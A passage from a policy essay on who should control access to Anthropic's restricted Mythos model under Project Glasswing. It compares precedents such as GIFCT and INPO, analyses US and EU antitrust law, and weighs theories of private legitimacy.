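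One company's error can therefore spread to several others. Suppose an archive uploads footage of a massacre as evidence for a future trial, and one platform's moderator mistakes it for propaganda. Other platforms may delete their copies too, and the archive may never learn that the removals were connected.

Only technology companies can be members, and they must meet published criteria. There were six in 2022, according to GIFCT's *Human Rights Policy* (2022). An applicant that isn't ready can work towards them with a GIFCT advisory team. This makes the forum easier for a small platform to join than most of the arrangements here, because the team will tell it what it lacks.

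Governments can't join GIFCT, but some have seats on its Independent Advisory Committee. Seven had seats in January 2022, and officials also took part in working groups and in the response to attacks, according to GIFCT (2022). To hold a seat, a government must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have committed themselves to human rights online. GIFCT reserves the majority of seats for civil society, broadly defined, and the chair for someone outside government.

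The committee has little formal power. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), it guides the operating board and writes an annual report on the forum's priorities and past performance. The founding companies have votes on the board, but the committee's chair sits on it without one. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who advises them.

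Civil society groups objected before the committee first met. In a letter to the founding companies, published by APC, a network that campaigns for internet rights, they expressed "deep skepticism" about the shared database and about companies coordinating removals. In a second letter in July, CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen* (2020), the groups warned GIFCT's director about the database's growing scope, the lack of transparency and the risk of "extra-legal censorship" by governments on the committee. An official who would need a court order to make a platform delete a video might get the same result by persuading the forum to widen its definition of terrorist content. The letters don't show that any government did this.

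GIFCT has answered some of the criticism. It wrote a human rights policy and asked START, an academic centre that studies terrorism, how to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to carry out START's recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. It has also widened the database to include attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and web addresses. That may well be justified, but the database's scope was one of the critics' concerns, and people whose posts are removed still have no vote on what it includes.

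### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety body, and the utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO inspects plants but doesn't ration anything. It sends teams with experience of running reactors to each plant and keeps their evaluations confidential. A plant manager is more likely to admit a problem to a colleague from another plant than in a report that journalists will read.

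Congress's audit office, the GAO, studied how INPO worked alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the summary of its report, *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), the industry hadn't created INPO to replace the NRC, and INPO had no legal authority over utilities. Yet the NRC says the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. NRC chair Ho Nieh told E&E News in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

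Utilities put up with this partly because an accident at one plant harms all of them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they share the cost of a serious accident at any American plant. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He gives no source for this, but it would explain why every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, even though membership is officially voluntary. It would also make expulsion a severe threat, though INPO isn't publicly known to have expelled any member.

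E&E News reports that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO began. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and only a thin steel lining was still holding in the pressure.

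A strong private inspector may also tempt the public one to do less. Two members of Congress requested GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) because they wanted to know whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Since the public can't read INPO's evaluations, it has to rely on the NRC to notice if INPO gets worse.

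After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered an oil industry body modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### The five compared

| | MAPP | linux-distros | IGSC | GIFCT | INPO |
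|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Details of flaws in Microsoft products | Reports of unpublished open-source flaws | DNA made to order | Shared fingerprints of terrorist content | Safety standards at nuclear plants |
| Who admits | Microsoft | The list, after public discussion | The consortium admits companies; each company accepts customers | GIFCT | INPO; every US nuclear utility belongs |
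| Published criteria | Yes, with sole discretion | Yes, nine | The screening protocol is public | Yes, six in 2022 | Members commit to INPO's performance objectives |
| Government's part | None in admission, but US and Chinese laws have affected membership | None stated | Guidance and conditions on research funding | Advisory seats, no membership | A separate regulator with legal powers |
| Removal | Suspension or expulsion; one firm expelled in 2012 after a leak | Leakers must investigate and report; no stated penalty | No case publicly known | No case publicly known | No case publicly known; peers apply pressure |
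| What went wrong | A leak in 2012, suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025 | Some embargoes overran, others collapsed within hours | Sellers outside the scheme; accuracy hard to test | Growing scope and little transparency, according to critics | Missed problems; outsiders can't read evaluations |

### Which lessons carry over?

Anthropic owns Mythos, decides who may use it and charges them for it. None of the five older gatekeepers is in quite the same position. Microsoft owns the information it shares, but it shares it for free, and doing so makes its own customers safer. The linux-distros list has nothing to sell. Gene synthesis companies come closest commercially because they sell what they screen, but a customer they refuse can often buy the same DNA from a competitor, while only Anthropic can supply Mythos.

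A DNA company loses a sale whenever it refuses an order, so the main worry is that it will be too lenient. Anthropic's interests are more mixed. Keeping someone out may please a large customer or a cloud provider it depends on, so unfair exclusion is also a worry. A shared minimum standard like the IGSC's protocol would help against leniency, but it wouldn't help a small security vendor that met the standard and was still refused access.

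AI coalitions face almost the same problem with outsiders as the DNA companies. As open-weight models improve, they take the place of the fifth of the DNA market that didn't screen orders. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because the supplier of an open-weight model doesn't see users' requests.

Openness about membership also applies to AI coalitions, at least in part. The linux-distros list names all its members, even though each receives details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic has a somewhat better excuse for keeping most Glasswing members' names private, because a thief who broke into a list member's mailbox would get a few weeks of flaws, while one who took over a Glasswing account could keep using the model to find new ones. But the risk of theft doesn't excuse deciding applications without any outside comment, which the list has invited for years.

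Anthropic could easily copy MAPP's reporting rule. If every Glasswing partner had to report its fixes to Anthropic each month, Anthropic could publish the missing totals without identifying anyone.

Microsoft's question about legal duties is just as useful, because an honest applicant may still be legally required to hand over what it finds to a government. A developer can ask about this at the start and limit what the applicant gets, as Microsoft now does, instead of trying to work out who was responsible after a leak. To treat applicants fairly, it would have to ask about every country's laws, including those of the United States.

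Tracing a leak should be easier with a hosted model than it was with SharePoint. Microsoft sent the same kind of information to about 100 firms and couldn't see what they did with it, but Anthropic can look up which account asked Mythos about a particular piece of code. Logs won't always show how an attacker learned of a flaw, because the attacker may have found it with a different model, and a customer exempt from data retention may leave little to examine.

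Time limits work much better for secrets about software flaws than for restrictions on models. A MAPP secret expires when the patch comes out, and one on linux-distros is supposed to expire within 14 days. Both arrangements can favor members over outsiders because outsiders don't have to wait long. A restriction on a model lasts for months, and new secrets keep arising during that time, so a bank outside Glasswing remains at a disadvantage. The experience of linux-distros also suggests that someone needs to enforce deadlines, since members sometimes miss ones they have all accepted.

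GIFCT shows that giving outsiders seats on a committee is not enough. Its committee has an independent chair and a civil society majority, which is more than Glasswing had, but the companies still hold the votes. Governments on such a committee could also use informal influence in place of a law. Critics already make this complaint about the US government's part in choosing early users of AI models.

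INPO may be the most admired of these gatekeepers, but it is the hardest to copy. The nearest equivalent would have engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic inspect how each other's companies vet users and guard models. Nuclear utilities accepted such inspections when most of them sold power in separate regions and had little to lose by showing each other their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. If one of them let a criminal group use a dangerous model, new regulation would probably affect both, but no law makes either pay for the other's accident. Without shared liability or a regulator able to act on the findings, a bad inspection report might have little effect.

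## Does such a coalition break competition law?

On the public evidence, Glasswing probably doesn't break competition law. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans separate firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides by itself whom to supply hasn't made such an agreement, and Anthropic appears to choose Glasswing's members by itself. If the members voted on who could join, the legal risk would be much greater.

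Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show harm to competition in a market, not only to its own business. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim can worry a large company.

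### Singh's case against Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, who studies antitrust at Yale, argued in April 2026 that Glasswing risks violating Section 1. In her article, *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, she treats the project as clearly a joint action by its members and identifies three dangers.

Glasswing's partners exchange technical data and good practice. Singh notes that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible violation even if nobody fixes a price, and she fears that some of the world's most powerful firms could come to align their behaviour in private. A court could also treat Glasswing as a group boycott, which can be per se illegal, if its members collectively keep others out.

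Singh's third concern is that coalition members get a head start. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers wait, leaving their products easier to attack once the model is public. CrowdStrike gets the model while smaller security firms don't. She also suspects that the safety argument may be a pretext, and points out that the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never occurred on a large scale.

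The browser example is less convincing now that Mozilla, whose browser competes with Google's, has also been allowed to test Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute's independent tests of the model also make the suspicion of pretext look weaker. The CrowdStrike example is better because a smaller vendor that loses customers while waiting for access may not win them back.

Whether her worry about information is justified depends on what the partners tell each other. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for competition law, issued a policy statement on cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement found that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and it distinguished such data from prices, costs, output and strategic plans. A description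 of a flaw in a shared library is technical threat data, but engineers coordinating a patch could easily also reveal when their company will ship its next product, which is not.

The partners also show their private code to the same supplier, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent American appeals court rulings on competitors that used the same pricing software. In both, the outcome depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' non-public data. Mythos doesn't set prices, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic uses one partner's code to advise another. It would be sensible for the contracts to forbid that use.

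### Did anyone agree to exclude anyone?

The weakest premise in Singh's argument is that the members exclude outsiders collectively. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), Colgate, a soap maker, had told dealers what prices to charge and refused to supply those that sold for less. The Supreme Court ruled for Colgate because the government hadn't accused it of making an agreement. Under what is called the Colgate doctrine, a private business that isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly may generally choose its customers, and may announce its conditions in advance.

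It covers most of what outsiders know about Glasswing. Anthropic owns the model, set the conditions and picked the partners. Anthropic also has an obvious reason of its own not to give its best model to its main competitor, so OpenAI's absence, which Singh finds interesting, can be explained without a conspiracy. Singh also listed Oracle as missing, but Anthropic later reported Oracle's results.

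Lobbying doesn't prove an agreement either. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a manufacturer cut off a dealer after other dealers complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a cut-off aren't enough, and that the plaintiff needs evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the manufacturer acted independently. If a large security vendor asked Anthropic to keep a smaller one out, and the smaller one didn't get in, that would look bad but wouldn't establish a violation, whereas an email in which Anthropic promised to keep it out would be evidence of an agreement.

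Even such a promise might not be per se illegal. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. A promise from Anthropic to a security vendor is an agreement between supplier and customer, so the rule of reason would apply. Google is also a customer, but it competes with Anthropic in AI models. An agreement between them to deny Mythos to a third AI developer would be much riskier legally for both.

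The Colgate doctrine protects Anthropic's choice of customers but not the terms of its contracts, because each contract is an agreement. The term most open to challenge was the duty to keep findings confidential, which Anthropic relaxed in May. Before then, a court would have had to weigh the harm to competitors who got no warning of a flaw against the danger of alerting attackers to it. Relaxing the duty removed most of the problem and weakened Singh's description of a closed circle.

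Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, even by a company acting alone. A plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. Monopoly power was more plausible in the first weeks after the April launch than in May, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly matched Mythos. Courts rarely make even a monopolist deal with its competitors. The main exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), involved a company that ended a long-standing joint ski pass with a smaller competitor. Removing an established member could therefore carry more legal risk than refusing a new applicant. The law is still developing, and in October 2026 a federal appeals court revived two class actions over a refusal to deal in the market for dental aligners, according to A&O Shearman (2026).

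### Four cases on admission and expulsion

The Supreme Court has long reviewed how competitors that run something together treat outsiders, and four of its decisions bear on admission and expulsion. They would apply much less directly to Glasswing than to a joint body like Akrites or to the independent body that Anthropic suggested at the launch could eventually take on such work.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the by-laws of a news cooperative owned by more than 1,200 newspapers broke the Sherman Act. The by-laws barred members from selling their news to outsiders. A newspaper that competed with an existing member could join only with that member's consent, or by paying a large fee and winning a majority vote of the members. The Court ruled against AP even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without it. AP could still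 have admission rules, but it could not hold an applicant's competition with existing members against the applicant. A coalition that controls a restricted model could therefore require secure accounts and proof of skill, but it could not give members a veto over their own competitors. Written criteria would help it show that competition had played no part in its admission decisions.

The next case, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), was about procedure. Harold Silver ran two securities businesses in Dallas that relied on private telephone lines to members of the Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him. It gave him no notice or hearing, and refused to tell him why despite his repeated requests. The Court ruled that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. A federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and that duty might have justified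 disconnecting him, but not without telling him the reasons and letting him answer them. Silver's situation closely resembles that of an AI user who loses access and can't find out why, but it differs in one important way, since he faced a group of competing firms rather than a single supplier.

Twenty-two years later the Court made procedure much less important. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) involved a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. The cooperative expelled Pacific without a hearing, and Pacific said the real reason was that Pacific also sold wholesale. Pacific could still buy from the warehouse, but lost its share of the profits. The Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal. The strict rule against boycotts would apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors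 needed. Otherwise Pacific had to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason.

A coalition that expels a member without a hearing may be acting lawfully if equivalent models are on sale elsewhere, but it is at much greater legal risk if it controls the only such model. A hearing is still useful as evidence. If the coalition writes down its reasons at the time, it can show a court that it expelled a member for sharing passwords, rather than asking the court to take its word for it.

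In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Practising dentists held six of the dental board's eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, who usually charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. It claimed immunity as a state agency, but the Court rejected the claim because the state hadn't actively supervised it. The mere possibility of supervision isn't enough. A supervisor must review the substance of decisions, must be able to veto or change them, and can't itself be active in the market.

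This doctrine protects the policies of American states, so it wouldn't directly settle what federal involvement means for Anthropic. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved, and the Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. So if Glasswing's partners did agree to exclude a competitor, having consulted an agency would not help them much. A binding order is different. When Anthropic cut off foreign users in June, it was obeying the Commerce Department, not acting on an agreement with its partners.

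Suppose Anthropic handed Mythos to an independent body, and its admissions committee of five security vendors rejected a small vendor without giving reasons. Under the AP decision, the committee would have broken the law if it rejected the vendor to protect its own members' sales. The vendor's best evidence would be that it met every published condition and that the committee admitted a weaker firm that didn't compete with any of its members. Under *Northwest*, the vendor's case would be stronger if no other developer offered a comparable model. The body could avoid most of this legal risk by keeping vendors off the committee, and it would lose little, because engineers with no stake in the market can assess a security plan just as well.

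### Can safety justify exclusion?

A coalition that agreed to exclude someone would say it was protecting the public. Courts don't accept the simplest form of this argument, which is that competition itself is bad for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

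In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists published in November, one antitrust expert cited this case and objected to any approach that lets agencies or courts offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Safety can still matter if it is connected to a legitimate joint task. Competition lawyers distinguish a "naked" restraint, whose only function is to limit competition, from one that a useful collaboration needs, as Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains for chemical companies. Requiring members to lock down their accounts makes a joint search for flaws workable, but barring them from selling security services to an outsider's customers contributes nothing to that search.

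In *Cement Manufacturers v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who were cheating them. By analogy, Anthropic could probably warn OpenAI that an account had been used for extortion and let OpenAI decide for itself how to respond. But if the two agreed that neither would supply anyone the other had rejected, they would be competitors jointly refusing a customer, and a tester wrongly rejected by one could not get a comparable model elsewhere.

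### Asking the government first

Singh's main remedy is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Singh suggests the department could examine how long Glasswing's exclusivity should last, what partners may exchange, and whether they use the model only to secure their systems or also to improve the products they sell.

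The procedure covers proposed conduct, so it is too late for a letter on Glasswing's April launch. Anthropic could still ask about a planned change, such as a joint admissions body. The department publishes the request and its answer, so outsiders would learn more about the rules. The department could still change its position after issuing a letter, and private plaintiffs could still sue, though Singh says a letter makes later enforcement much less likely.

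The department can act quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of getting the information they needed. In April 2020 the department told five medical distributors, among them McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it wouldn't challenge their joint work with the government to find and deliver protective equipment. The department also set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2014, when it cleared a platform, run by a firm called CyberPoint, on which companies could share details of attacks.

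Companies have had less general guidance to rely on since December 2024, when the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described that work as still in progress in July, and no replacement was publicly known by early December.

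The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives one kind of cooperation firmer protection by letting private companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so the Act fits the exchange of findings between Glasswing partners well. But it expressly doesn't permit boycotts, price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists or competitive plans, and it doesn't protect members who keep others out of the coalition.

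The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but its current extension ends on 11 December. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed another extension four days later (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the law in force until 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not begun its floor debate.

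A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said some organisations stopped sharing threat information entirely when the Act lapsed in 2025. If it lapses again, companies can fall back on the 2014 policy statement, as Mayer Brown (2025) suggested, but the statement only explains how the agencies interpret competition law and can't block a private lawsuit.

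### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and exchanging sensitive information can count as one. Companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market.

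European law would probably treat Glasswing much as American law does. Article 101 does not cover a supplier's truly independent choice of customers, though Article 102 limits what a dominant company may do alone. The European defence for restrictive agreements is somewhat more favourable to a security coalition than American law is, because it counts better and safer products as a benefit. The defence also requires that the restriction be necessary, which would be harder to show if the coalition had left out qualified European security vendors.

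### Complaints so far

No competition authority is publicly known to have challenged Glasswing or Daybreak, and no rejected applicant is known to have sued. The Justice Department has been watching the industry more generally. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

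The one major lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow AI development, not to control access to models. Four consumers filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. It followed an essay in which Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself and for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on such public statements and uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

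A court could rule for the consumers without deciding anything about access to restricted models, because an agreement to slow down limits what competitors produce, while Glasswing limits who may buy. Still, the suit shows how plaintiffs can use executives' remarks as evidence. If Anthropic and OpenAI announced a joint list of banned users, a plaintiff would have little need for secret documents to prove that the companies had agreed.

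Officials have shown little interest in granting an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from competitors. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one. He was considering updating the cyber guidance to cover AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Most of the specialists in the Chamber's November survey also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters.

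A security vendor that Anthropic refused would have difficulty starting a case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before it can demand the defendant's documents. Those facts would most likely be in the partners' contracts and correspondence with Anthropic, which are not public.

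## Can private companies legitimately decide this?

Competition law probably lets Anthropic pick its customers, but that doesn't make its choices legitimate. If Anthropic turns away a hospital's software supplier, the hospital could still ask why a company in San Francisco gets to decide how soon that software becomes safe. Owning the model doesn't fully answer that question, because the hospital never agreed to the arrangement and its patients bear the risk.

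### Power, acceptance and right

Anthropic has the power to decide who uses Mythos because it controls access to the model. A survey could show whether people accept its decisions, but neither that finding nor the company's power would settle the moral question of whether it has the right to make them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls widespread belief in the right to rule "sociological" legitimacy and the right itself "normative" legitimacy.

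On their account, an institution has the right to rule if the people who run it are morally justified in making rules and penalizing people who break them, and if the people under those rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. For example, someone who has joined a club has a reason to follow its rules, even one they find silly.

Glasswing's members resemble the club member because they agreed to Anthropic's terms, but a software maker that Anthropic refused has made no such agreement. If Anthropic has the right to decide, the software maker should put up with a refusal it thinks mistaken and argue for better rules. If Anthropic has only the power to decide, the software maker must still obey the law but has no particular duty to respect the refusal.

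An institution can have the right to rule and still make unfair decisions. Buchanan and Keohane hold legitimacy to a lower standard than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need working institutions. When critics call an institution legitimate but flawed, they mean that people should reform it rather than abolish it.

### Consent, results and procedure

Political theorists trace the right to rule to three main sources. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two of them, as Schmidt (2010) explains in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. "Input" legitimacy comes from the participation and representation of the people affected, and "output" legitimacy comes from policies that solve their problems. Schmidt adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how openly and accountably officials reach their decisions.

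For a water utility that wants access to Mythos, input legitimacy would mean that someone represents it when Anthropic sets the admission criteria. Output legitimacy would mean fewer successful attacks on water systems. Throughput legitimacy would mean that the utility could read the criteria, make its case and learn the reasons for any refusal.

These grounds can't freely replace one another. According to *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019), scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, and vice versa. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both. A fair, well-run admissions office wouldn't justify a restriction that protected nobody. If some members had got in through lobbying, repairing thousands of flaws would still look partly like a favour to the well connected.

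Anthropic has almost no input legitimacy, because the people who depend on the world's software have no common government that could have authorised it. Scharpf saw a milder form of this problem in the European Union. He concluded that the EU had to rely mostly on results, because Europeans lacked the shared identity that a European democracy would need. Anthropic also has to rely on results, but its record is mixed. A great many flaws have been found, but outsiders can confirm few open-source repairs. Its procedures therefore matter more, though they can't establish its legitimacy on their own.

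### A standard for institutions that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules that affect billions of people who never voted for them. They first reject three simpler tests. The consent of all states isn't enough, because many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies isn't enough, because a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining. A global vote isn't possible, because the world has no shared political community to hold one.

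Their own standard has five main parts:

- **Consent of democratic states.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution, though a few may stay out.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
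- **Integrity.** Its conduct must not diverge grossly and repeatedly from its own procedures and goals. The authors' example is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
- **Epistemic virtues.** It must produce reliable information, get it to the people who hold the institution to account, and let outsiders challenge the terms of that accountability, including who gets to judge.

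Outsiders can find out whether democratic states consent to an institution, but they often can't tell whether it meets the next three conditions. This makes the last condition especially important. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. An institution that persistently withholds the information people need to judge it is therefore presumptively illegitimate, even if nobody has caught it doing harm.

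They allow an exception, which Anthropic's defenders need. An institution may fail some of the substantive conditions and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if having no institution would be very bad, and if it is able and willing to correct its faults.

The standard fits Anthropic poorly as a seller of software, since an ordinary shop has no duty to explain why it stopped selling knives. It fits much better when the company decides, for the sake of public safety, who gets protected first. Although a company isn't the WTO, Keohane later adapted the standard to places with neither a strong government nor a democratic public, which describes AI access in April 2026 fairly well. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, also holds that the requirements vary, depending partly on which communities have to accept an institution's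 authority.

### Answering to several audiences

Even if Glasswing met every condition, some people would judge it by other standards. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* studies private bodies that regulate across borders without a legal mandate, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Such a body needs acceptance from groups that Black calls its "legitimacy communities", which may accept it for quite different reasons. A timber supplier may accept the Council because certified wood sells, while the supplier's customers may accept it because they care about forests.

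Black calls acceptance out of self-interest "pragmatic", and the research she draws on finds it less durable than acceptance on moral grounds. Acceptance lasts longest when people can't imagine an alternative. Glasswing's members have a strong pragmatic reason to support it, because Anthropic gave them its best model and credits to use it. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement is right.

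People who judge a regulator on principle also disagree about which principle to apply. Black sorts their demands into four kinds, and Glasswing faces all of them. A rejected penetration tester wants written rules and a fair hearing, which is a constitutional demand. A group that protects journalists wants help to go to those in most danger, which is a demand for justice. A bank's security chief mainly wants the programme to work. A member of the European Parliament wants to know who represents Europeans.

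A regulator that satisfies one group can lose the support of another. Glasswing's first secrecy rules suited partners who wanted confidentiality, but not the banks outside the project that needed warnings. According to research that Black cites, ICANN, which manages internet domain names, repeatedly changed its structure to suit different critics and ended up with little legitimacy with anyone.

A private body can also gain legitimacy by working with an organisation that people already trust. Anthropic launched Glasswing with the Linux Foundation among its partners, and later stressed its collaboration with the US government. But supporters usually want something in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the IMF to help enforce them. Neither would accept its blacklists of countries, so it had to give them up. The US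 government's support for Anthropic has come with a role in admissions, which may reassure an American power company but worry a German one.

Black explains why people accept regulators without arguing that they should. Her work can help Anthropic find out whose support it lacks, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic deserves that support.

### The case for letting the companies decide

The simplest argument is that Anthropic built Mythos and may refuse to sell it. Hardly anyone believes a company must sell a dangerous product to everyone who asks, and a company that sells to only some people has to choose them somehow.

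Anthropic makes a related argument in its lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows it to make decisions that safeguard the public even if the government opposes them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supported the lawsuit but noted in May that a court had so far upheld the label. A win would protect Anthropic from punishment by the government, but it wouldn't give a refused applicant any reason to respect Anthropic's choice of customers.

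Anthropic's staff also know the model best. In early April, only they and a few outside testers knew in any detail what Mythos could do. That knowledge is a good reason to let them judge how dangerous the model is and which safeguards work. It is a weaker reason to let them decide who needs protection most, because they can understand how Mythos builds an exploit without knowing which dialysis clinics depend on which software.

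Speed is a better argument. Anthropic could restrict the model the day it decided to. President Trump signed his executive order eight weeks after the Glasswing launch, and the government's framework for selecting partners took almost four months. Anthropic forecast that defenders would have a head start of 8 to 14 months. If everyone had waited for the framework, between a quarter and half of that time would have passed before any defender used the model.

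In April there was also no public body ready to take over. The government's testing centre had agreements to evaluate models but no legal mandate to distribute them. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, would have been an obvious candidate, but the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). In *The Mythos Paradox*, benvanroo calls Glasswing the most responsible option available, given the hostility between Anthropic and the government and the lack of any official channel for a handover. He still considers it a structural problem that a private company set the order of access and left the federal government out of the first group.

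Defenders can cite respectable precedents for private authority over public safety, but these differ from Anthropic's case. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* mentions Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier whose safety standards building codes, insurers and retailers adopted, and FINRA, an industry body that supervises American brokers. Underwriters Laboratories became an authority by judging other companies' products, and FINRA works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic was judging who should get its own product, and no regulator was supervising the choice.

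Together, these arguments justify Anthropic in acting first but not in deciding indefinitely, because the two best ones, speed and the lack of a public alternative, get weaker every month.

### The case against

Singh points out that these companies created the danger they are guarding against. Anthropic therefore has a duty to contain it, but that duty doesn't give it the right to decide who gets protection, just as a chemical company's duty to contain a leak doesn't give it the right to decide which neighbours get gas masks. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would have built such a model within about a year anyway. That may reduce its blame, but every developer in a race can say the same about its rivals.

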